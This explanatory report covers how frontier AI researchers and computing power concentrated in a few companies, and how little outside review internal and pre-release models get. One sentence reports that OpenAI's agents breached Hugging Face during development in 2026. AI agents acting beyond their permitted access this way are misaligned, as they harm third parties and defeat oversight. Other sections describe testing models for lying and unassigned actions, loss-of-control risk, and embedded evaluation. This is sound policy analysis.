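# The concentration of AI researchers and computing power in a few companies, and the safety of private AI development

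## What is concentrated, what is kept private, and why safety is involved

A frontier developer, or lab, is one of the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing power, set out to estimate who uses the world's AI chips and covered five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Since about 2012, a small number of technology companies have hired many of the researchers in deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading models, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Large technology companies have also come to own most of the computing power these models need.

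Private companies therefore build and test the most capable AI systems internally, often use them before any customer does, and largely decide what outsiders learn about this work. Drug and aircraft makers also develop their products privately, but public authorities scrutinize the process. In AI, most outside scrutiny happens because the company has agreed to it.

### How developers make a leading model

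AI researchers design a model, gather and clean the text, images and other data it will learn from, and test ideas in small experiments before committing to a large one. Even the small experiments need compute, which means computing work or the chips that do it. Answering a chatbot user's question occupies chips in a data centre for only seconds, while a developer's own research uses vastly more compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and by the filing's estimate less than a third went to serving customers.

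The chips then train the model, starting with pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. As a rough calculation, if one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, then 100,000 chips running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. In real runs, chips work well below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

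During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that it can return to an earlier version if later changes make the model worse. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently, so a test of the last one may reveal little about what an earlier one would have done.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet trained for a particular task. In post-training, staff show the model good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as a correct sum. This takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour. Developers alternate between post-training and internal testing, in which they examine what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers usually give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*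 describes. Some tests look for dangerous skills, for example in hacking or biology, and others for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. Testing requires specialists and time, and even then the results may not carry over to situations outside the test, as several evaluators told NPR.

Staff also start to use the model themselves before it is released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. Staff typically use the model to write software, including software for building the next model. This requires chips to run the model and, more sensitively, permission for it to access the company's own files and machines. That access is one reason why some risks arise before release.

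Public release, if it happens, is the last stage. The developer combines the model with a chat window, filters and other software, and offers it to customers through a website or an interface that other companies' programs can use. Some developers also let anyone download the model itself. At release, developers often publish a system card, a document reporting their tests. Serving millions of users again requires a great many chips, as well as staff to monitor for problems and issue updates.

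Public release has become less certain. Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that developers would keep a growing number of systems for internal use only, possibly for the systems' entire service lives. By November 2026, people were openly discussing this possibility. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who described a debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. The sources also said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. Readers cannot check these anonymous accounts, but some public evidence supports them, since both companies have presented mathematical proofs from models that the public cannot use.

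### Three claims that people run together

A common complaint about the AI industry is that a few companies hold the researchers and computing power, that they keep much of their work secret, and that nobody outside checks their safety tests. The evidence for these three claims is not equally good, and each could be true even if the others were false.

There is strong evidence that compute is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. Only Google and Meta are also among the five developers named earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and get it mainly from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. "Few firms" can therefore mean the companies that own the chips or those that build the models, and a company can lead in building models while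 relying on others for chips.

Cost also limits how many companies can compete, although estimates vary. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a commentator's survey of the industry, puts it in the billions and says that only five companies have been able to spend that much. In the commentator's judgement, three of those five have had little success for their money.

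Secrecy concerns how much a company discloses, meaning how much information about its models, methods, tests or incidents it gives to the public, a government or another outside party. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and least of all about the systems that only company staff use. However, the report describes some developers as highly transparent, such as the makers of the language model Apertus, and accepts that companies sometimes have to withhold information to protect trade secrets.

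Outside review is the examination of a developer's models or safety practices by people it does not employ. AI companies do get some outside review, but it tends to be short and late, and it depends on the company's consent. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. By its own published account, it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days and got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR found in September 2026 that no law requires evaluation by outsiders; the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Its publisher, Apollo Research, does such testing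 and wants more access.

An industry can be concentrated without being secretive. If three companies owned every large data centre on earth and published everything, including their data, code, checkpoints and failed tests, the industry would be extremely concentrated but have no secrets. Particle physics is a little like this, because one laboratory, CERN, runs the only collider of its size and publishes its results. The three companies would still have a good deal of power, because people who could read everything but had no chips could not repeat the training runs and would have no say in what the companies train next.

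A small start-up can be as secretive as a large company. Ten people can rent chips, download a free model, train it further and keep their methods private. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly produce a model better than the best existing ones, so such a start-up would not be at the frontier. But a market of a thousand such firms would be secretive despite its low concentration, and evaluators would struggle to visit them all.

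A firm can also keep its secrets while being strictly inspected. Stix and colleagues looked at how other industries handle research on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft and drugs. Common arrangements included risk evaluations, oversight procedures, limits on who inside may have access, and "targeted transparency", which means giving safety-critical information to those who need it. For example, a regulator can learn how a new pesticide behaves without the formula being made public.

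AI companies have started to try embedded evaluation, in which an outside reviewer works inside a developer with access meant to approach that of its staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. According to the OpenAI post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the material on offer includes checkpoints, source code and training data, though each assessor gets only what its own evaluation needs.

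One of the four has published its terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the non-profit's staff may study a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. It may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report before publication, and Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. The pilot thus allows outside review while keeping some information private. It falls short of strict inspection because OpenAI controls the access, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's.

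Some secrecy helps external review. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need privacy, above all for their test questions. If the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can inspect sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. The public then has to trust the inspector, so this is an improvement only if the inspector is competent and free to report bad news. A company can also disclose information without review, for example by publishing a long system card that no outsider has checked.

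Concentration, secrecy and safety are separate problems, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. Splitting a large developer in two would not stop either company from keeping secrets. Requiring both to publish their test results would not give a university any chips or show its researchers whether the tests were any good.

### The harms at issue

Four kinds of harm come up in the debate. An accident during development is damage a model causes while staff are still training or testing it, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person with a model's help, such as breaking into a company's computers or making a biological weapon. Loss of human control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Concentration of power, as distinct from concentration of chips, means one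 company or group gains so much economic or political strength that others can no longer restrain it. Stix and colleagues fear that using advanced AI inside a company could bring this about before anyone outside noticed.

People use "loss of control" in two senses. The definition above comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, before the incidents of 2026, so that judgement is now less reassuring. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose state sued OpenAI in November 2026, applies the phrase to 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. Those are allegations in a lawsuit, and under the report's stricter definition, an incident that a company manages to stop is an accident rather than a loss of control.

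Withholding a model from the public makes it harder for strangers to misuse, and some of the people in Mills's account see keeping the strongest models inside the top companies as a solution. But this does much less to prevent the other harms, which can occur without a release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Publishing everything is also risky, since the details that help an honest critic may also help a thief or an attacker. The question is when private development by a few firms raises the risk of these harms, and what would lower it.

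## How companies hired the deep-learning researchers

In 2012, most people who knew how to train deep neural networks worked at universities, and many of their colleagues thought the method was a dead end. A deep neural network consists of many layers of simple connected units. That autumn, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered one in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from their program's five best guesses for about 15% of the photographs, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

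Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, attribute the breakthrough to the arrival, at about the same time, of a large public collection of labelled images, graphics chips that could train bigger networks, and better learning methods. Big technology companies could supply more data and chips than any university, but they employed few people who had trained a deep network. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, estimated in early 2014 that the world had about 50 experts in the field, many of them graduate students.

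### Start-ups first, then professors

The Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for his work, according to Technology Times, but he thought he could get more. Companies often pay far more to acquire a business than to hire a few academics, so he and his two students founded DNNresearch, which had no products. In December 2012 he auctioned it by email from a hotel at Lake Tahoe. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, treats the sale as the start of the industry's race. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and a two-year-old London start-up called DeepMind all bid. Google won with $44 million, by 3M's account, or nearly $15 million for each of the three employees, who joined Google in 2013.

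In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind too, for between $400 million and about $650 million, according to press reports. Bengio thought that DeepMind employed about a dozen of his 50 experts and that Google had bought it mainly for them. DeepMind's founders were worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and researchers were scarce enough that the founders could make Google promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership, so the public could not check whether the board had any power or whether Google had kept its promise. The founders then negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but in 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks.

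Other companies hired professors directly. Facebook recruited Yann LeCun of New York University in December 2013 to start its AI laboratory, and he kept a part-time professorship. In May 2014 Baidu made Andrew Ng its chief scientist. Ng was a Stanford professor who had helped start Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning team, in 2011. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, later took leave from Stanford to run AI at Google's cloud business.

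In early 2015 Uber announced a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, and within months it had recruited about 40 researchers and engineers from the university's robotics centre to work on self-driving cars.

Companies hired students next. Doctoral students in deep learning had once expected to compete for a few university posts, but they could now earn far more at a company, often working alongside the professors whose papers had drawn them to the subject. Companies also had the computing power for experiments that universities could not afford.

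### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced that December as a non-profit laboratory. Google's lead was one of their main worries. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that if somebody was going to develop powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the announcement, the founders promised research for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without a need to earn a financial return.

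American non-profits must disclose what they pay their best-paid staff, so OpenAI's early tax filings are a rare public record of what AI researchers were paid. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) cites this figure as a sign of the competition universities faced. Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, received more than $800,000 for less than a full year. OpenAI had only 52 employees at the time, and it spent most of its money on pay and benefits.

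OpenAI was founded to counter Google, but it had to recruit from the same small group of people and pay competitive salaries. It gave researchers another possible employer but did nothing to bring them back to universities. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm, in its own words "to rapidly increase our investments in compute and talent".

### How many left, and who they were

A 2023 paper in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, summarised in Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, used data on North American universities and found that 21% of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2004 and almost 70% did so in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI faculty rose eightfold from 2006. Between 2000 and 2020, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% to 38%. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with universities,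 held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. These last two measures include companies' joint work with universities, so they don't show that universities had dropped out.

Akcigit and colleagues looked beyond new graduates, linking people who had published AI papers to US employment records and following 42,000 researchers for two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Adjusted for inflation, pay for the top-earning 1% in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top-earning 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

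The same data suggest that large, established companies gained most from a second wave of hiring. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. After that year, the share of AI academics under 40 who left for large old firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the share who left for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues define large old firms as those with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history. Google, founded in 1998, would have reached 20 years in about 2018, so part of the rise may be hiring that Google was already doing but that had not previously counted in this group. Facebook, founded in 2004, would have been too young to count throughout the data, which end in 2021. The overall rise in departures does not depend on how firms are classified.

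Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced researchers' moves through their publications and found that deep-learning specialists and highly cited researchers were especially likely to leave academia, often moving from elite universities to companies such as Google and Facebook. Some researchers moved from companies to universities. Their 2025 follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to leave academia.

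Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* reports an estimate, also from 2025, that a highly cited researcher with about five years' experience was 100 times as likely to leave for a company within a year as a ten-year veteran with average citations. The estimate comes from a statistical model and compares two extremes, and it does not mean that most highly cited early-career researchers left. Akcigit and colleagues put the departure rate for all AI academics under 40 at 6.6% in 2021. Even a rate like that adds up over a decade, particularly if the most cited researchers are the ones who leave.

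Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to count individual professors. They found that 211 AI professors left North American universities for business from 2004 to 2018, with one leaving in the first year and 40 in the last. Seventy of them kept their university posts, as LeCun had. Between 2005 and 2011, the professors who left in a given year accounted for about 5% of all citations to AI faculty at the universities concerned. By 2018, the share was almost 19%.

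The professors' destinations were more varied than the famous cases suggest. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of them, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, about a quarter of the total. Another 62 founded start-ups, and some went to banks. Carnegie Mellon lost the most tenured professors, 16. The count leaves out research staff who were never on the tenure track, so it would miss many of the people Uber hired from Carnegie Mellon.

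### What universities lost

When a professor leaves, the university loses teaching as well as research. To estimate the effect of this loss, Gofman and Jin studied 504 people who graduated from North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI start-ups. They compared universities that had lost many AI professors with those that had lost few, allowing for lasting differences between universities and for general changes from year to year.

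When a university lost more tenured AI professors, classes graduating four to six years later produced fewer AI founders, and those founders raised less money. After a fairly large increase in departures (one standard deviation), the number of founders fell by nearly 5% and early funding by about 20%, or $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect.

The damage appeared among students most of whom enrolled after the professors had left, which fits the paper's explanation that the students missed out on knowledge. If the professors had simply taken their best students with them, the damage should have appeared among students who already knew them. Start-ups in other kinds of information technology showed no similar effect, so a general decline at the affected universities is unlikely to be the cause. The numbers are small, though. The average university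 in the sample produced less than one AI founder a year, and Stanford alone accounted for 125 of the 504 founders.

Counting founders captures only part of the loss, and the effect on outside scrutiny may matter more for safety. Ahmed told Eastwood that the outflow leaves fewer academics to train the next generation. Thompson pointed out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model to compare it with, which takes money as well as skill. Companies most want to hire the academics who are best able to do such work. A professor who keeps a university post while working for a company can still teach, but is poorly placed to be an independent critic of that company.

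### What companies gave back

In the same years, companies published much of their best work and trained many newcomers. Google made the transformer paper public, and rivals built their products on it. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, two free toolkits for building neural networks, became standard in university laboratories. From 2016 Google ran a year-long residency for people who wanted to learn deep-learning research. Thompson, who worries about the shift, told Eastwood that industry's ability to do AI research better "isn't something to vilify", because it brings cheaper and better products.

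This is a good defence of a few famous laboratories in the 2010s, but a weaker one of the whole movement into industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics who moved from one university to another, so that everyone compared had changed jobs. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than they otherwise would have and producing more than six times as many patents, from a low base. Industry's share of AI researchers grew by 20 percentage points over the two decades, but its share of AI papers grew by only five points. Companies published more in total, mainly because they employed many more people.

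"Industry" in these figures covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks, so the average may understate how much researchers at Google or Facebook published in those companies' most open years. Researchers who were tired of writing papers may also have been more eager to leave academia. Still, the drop in publishing began well before the leading companies became openly secretive. In a 2025 follow-up, Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work also tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved.

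### The talent market of 2025 and 2026

Reported pay offers reached a new high in 2025. In June, Altman said that Meta, formerly Facebook, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that such terms were for a few senior people and were not simple signing bonuses. Later that summer, the press reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme. That is over $60 million a year, more than 20 times what the best-paid 1% of industry researchers earned in 2021, even after adjusting for inflation. Much of such a package is usually in shares and depends on conditions, and a handful of offers is weak evidence of what ordinary researchers earn.

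Google bought DNNresearch in 2013 to get its people. In a newer kind of deal, a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its founders and leading researchers, but does not buy the business. The investors get their money, and the remaining staff carry on without their leaders. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, paying about $650 million, and Google did it with Character.AI that August for about $2.7 billion. The second deal brought Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, back to Google. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion in a similar deal with Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. Meta used a variation in June 2025, when it bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work.

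These deals can escape merger review by competition authorities because nobody buys the start-up outright. But Britain's authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, and then cleared it.

Some economists suspect that companies hire researchers partly to keep them away from rivals, as a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argues. Critics of the industry point to researchers who must sit out paid "garden leave" before joining a competitor. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* is sceptical, and cites Ronald Coase's remark that his fellow economists turn to monopoly as an explanation whenever they do not understand a business practice. High pay alone does not show that a company is trying to keep researchers from rivals, since it would also pay a great deal for someone it badly needed. Knowing how many well-paid researchers have no real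 work to do would help, but companies do not publish that.

AI companies have also recruited economists. Jewish World Review reported in July 2026 that Alexander Imas had joined Google and that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek had joined Anthropic. All three had studied the possible economic benefits of advanced AI, and all were on leave from their universities. They may return understanding the technology better than they could have from outside, but in the meantime there are fewer independent experts on its effects.

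Researchers have also been leaving the large developers to start their own companies. A group from OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, announced Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company. But the larger companies soon hired some of the founders away. In 2025 Meta recruited Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines.

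### Concentrating or spreading?

The newest figures on graduates complicate the story of an exodus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives these numbers for new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada:

| Year | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
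| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

The shares leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations. If they are included, industry took about 63% of new PhDs in 2024. Stanford HAI is only partly right that the recent fall challenges the idea of a brain drain. Industry took slightly more new PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, and its share fell because the number of graduates grew and nearly all the additional graduates stayed in academia. Universities are therefore keeping a larger share of new PhDs, but the table does not show whether they are keeping their most sought-after professors, and an academic job can be a temporary research post that ends with a move to a company.

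Companies' share of notable AI models has grown. Of the 95 that Epoch AI recorded for 2025, companies made 87 on their own and universities made one, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of the 95, or 44%. These counts are only indirect evidence of where the best researchers work, because Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and making one takes chips as well as people.

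AI researchers may also be spreading across more countries. By Stanford HAI's count, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year alone. Akcigit and colleagues found that 55% of the AI researchers in American industry between 2011 and 2021 came from abroad. The United States still attracts more researchers than it loses, but if the decline lasts, more of the next generation will work elsewhere. That would not necessarily weaken the large developers, which can open offices abroad, as Google did when it bought DeepMind.

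The evidence suggests that researchers are spreading out, while the most capable models still come from a few companies. There are more AI researchers than ever, more of the new ones stay in universities, and senior people keep founding companies. These figures do not show how many leading researchers each frontier developer employs, so it is hard to say whether leading researchers are becoming more concentrated.

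Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026) argues that universities should commit to public-interest work instead of trying to match industry's salaries. Its example is a group of Swiss institutions that are building AI together as a public good. Such a commitment may well attract researchers who care more about independence than money, but they would still need enough computing power to test their ideas on large models, and companies own most of that computing power.

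## How computing power and money concentrated

In 2012 a doctoral student could afford the computing power for a world-leading result. Krizhevsky spent five or six days training the network that won the ImageNet challenge, using two consumer gaming graphics cards. The training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the arithmetic in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Epoch AI put the largest training run known in 2025, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many.

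### Why a lead in compute tends to grow

Companies pay for such runs because the benefit is fairly predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls smoothly as training compute grows. If a developer chooses the model's size well, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. The formula does not predict which new skills a better model will have, but models have become useful enough that companies have kept paying for these increases.

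A training run costs the same however many people use the model afterwards. If the run costs $700 million, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $7 from each of them, while a company with one million has to recover $700. Companies with popular products also need more chips to serve their users. In 2018 OpenAI noted that most neural network computing went into running finished models for users, and that companies could use the same chips for training.

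*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of earlier research, describes the resulting cycle, in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money buys more compute. This is broadly right, but revenue alone has not been enough. A developer has to commit money to its next model before it knows how well the current one will sell, and its bills rise quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. So developers have also needed wealthy investors, and the cloud companies were the ones that could supply chips as well as money.

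### The first years of growth

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published the first widely read measurement of the growth in computing used to train AI models in May 2018. They took well-known results from 2012 onwards and counted the operations needed to train each model. Where a paper gave too little detail for a count, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and assumed that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed. They aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true figure.

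They found that the compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the 2012 to 2014 results in the study used one to eight chips, and large runs in the next two years used 10 to 100.

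Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest AI training runs of 2018 cost a few million dollars to buy. A rich university could still have afforded that. But Amodei and Hernandez advised governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming expensive.

The computing power used to train language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which means it doubles roughly every five months. That is slower than the earlier doubling every 3.4 months, but still faster than any university's budget grows.

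Google foresaw the cost of neural networks earlier than most. By its own later account, it realised in 2013 that they might force it to double its number of data centres. It responded by designing its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which went from design to working use in 15 months. The chips had been running in its data centres since 2015 (Jouppi, 2017, *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*), but Google kept the project quiet until May 2016. By Google's account, the TPU did about ten times as much machine-learning work per watt as the alternatives. The first version could only run finished models, but the second, in 2017, could also train them. Few organisations had enough of their own computing work to justify designing a chip, and those that did could now do the same work for less money than everyone else.

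### Who dropped out

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, looked for the effects on research in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences dealt with AI and the other 47 with subjects that deep learning had barely touched, such as mobile computing. Ahmed and Wahed treated the 2012 ImageNet result as an unexpected shock. They used the 47 other conferences to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the shock, and then compared the prediction with the actual number.

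| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The best-known universities shared in the boom with companies, while lower-ranked ones lost ground. Companies added about 41 papers a year per conference written jointly with universities, and only about eight on their own. They worked with the top 50 universities about six times as often as with those ranked 301 to 500.

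Ahmed and Wahed tested the method by applying it to software-engineering conferences, and then by assuming the shock had come in 2009. Neither test showed an effect, as expected if the method is sound. The loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 hardly changes with the choice of ranking. The gain for the top 50 is less certain, since it falls from 40 papers with the QS ranking to 19 with the *US News* ranking.

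Ahmed and Wahed's evidence that compute caused the split is weaker than their evidence that the split occurred. They found that it widened as the compute in leading models grew, but they had only one compute figure for each year, and many other things were rising in the same years. After 2012 large companies also had more data than universities, and they were hiring the researchers. The wording of papers at one large AI conference is stronger evidence. Companies and top universities wrote more about graphics chips, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and about keeping computing costs down. A shortage of chips at the lower-ranked universities could explain this, but so could a shortage of people trained in deep learning.

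In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted models instead of papers. From 650 notable models, they selected the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period. Academic teams made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up only of company researchers trained about 81%. The researchers excluded models that were notable only because many people used them, since those come mostly from companies and would have exaggerated the trend.

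The gap is widest for language and image models. Of the 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a network), companies working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one. The largest such model from an academically led team, a model of proteins, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, but used less than 1% as much compute as the largest company model.

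Besiroglu and colleagues also point to causes other than money. Running thousands of chips together takes full-time engineers, while doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Academics may also be less interested in enlarging a method that already works, because doing so rarely yields a new idea. So some of the 81% reflects what universities chose to study, and giving them chips would not reverse all of it.

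Ownership of AI supercomputers also shifted from the public sector to companies. In 2019 the most powerful was Summit, also at Oak Ridge, which had 27,648 chips and had cost about $200 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public information on about 500 such machines and found that companies' share of their total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in early 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. By March 2025 the most powerful was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. El Capitan, the largest known government machine, cost about $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance.

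The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The shift toward private ownership is still clear, because governments announce their machines while companies often hide theirs, and a fuller count would probably show an even larger private share. Academics can rent chips from companies, but Pilz and colleagues think most could not afford more than a few thousand, even for a short time.

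### What one large run costs

To calculate the price of a training run, Epoch AI divides the total number of operations by the number that one chip actually performs in a second, converts the result to hours, and multiplies by the hourly price of a chip.

Suppose that an Nvidia H100 manages 40% of its rated speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and rents for $2 an hour. A run the size of Grok 4's then works out as follows:

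- 5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ per second = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds
- 1.25 × 10¹² ÷ 3,600 ≈ 350 million chip-hours
- 350 million × $2 ≈ $700 million

This would take about 72 days on all 200,000 of Colossus's chips. A university department with 64 chips, a good number for a department, would need about 620 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours and $490 million, which implies that each chip did about 40% more useful work per hour than in this example. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 29,000 American households use in a year. At either price, the run costs far more than a university can afford, and the university would need more than four centuries to complete it.

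Companies also have to pay for experiments before the final training run, and many of these fail. Epoch AI cites projections, which it calls quite uncertain, that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on compute to train models in 2024 and another $1 billion on research compute. A company that could raise only $700 million, enough for one run, would have to succeed on its first attempt.

### Cloud companies become investors

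Despite these costs, newcomers caught up with the companies that were already ahead. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared each company's largest published training runs. Google's laboratories led for much of the 2010s, but by 2023 the largest known run was OpenAI's, for GPT-4. Anthropic, then only two years old, had trained Claude 2 with more than half the estimated compute of Google's PaLM 2.

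Companies that owned data centres helped fund the newer AI developers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and raised its total to about $13 billion over the next few years. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google had invested in Anthropic too. The US Federal Trade Commission, a competition authority, ordered these companies to hand over details of the deals and published a staff report on them in January 2025.

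According to the commission, the investors received shares or part of the developer's future revenue, and some also gained rights to be consulted or limits on the developer's dealings with their rivals. The developer got money and discounted computing, but had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion on such terms and the developer spends $3 billion of it on the investor's chips, the investor gets most of its cash back as sales and keeps the shares. An ordinary investment fund has no chips to sell, so it cannot match that offer.

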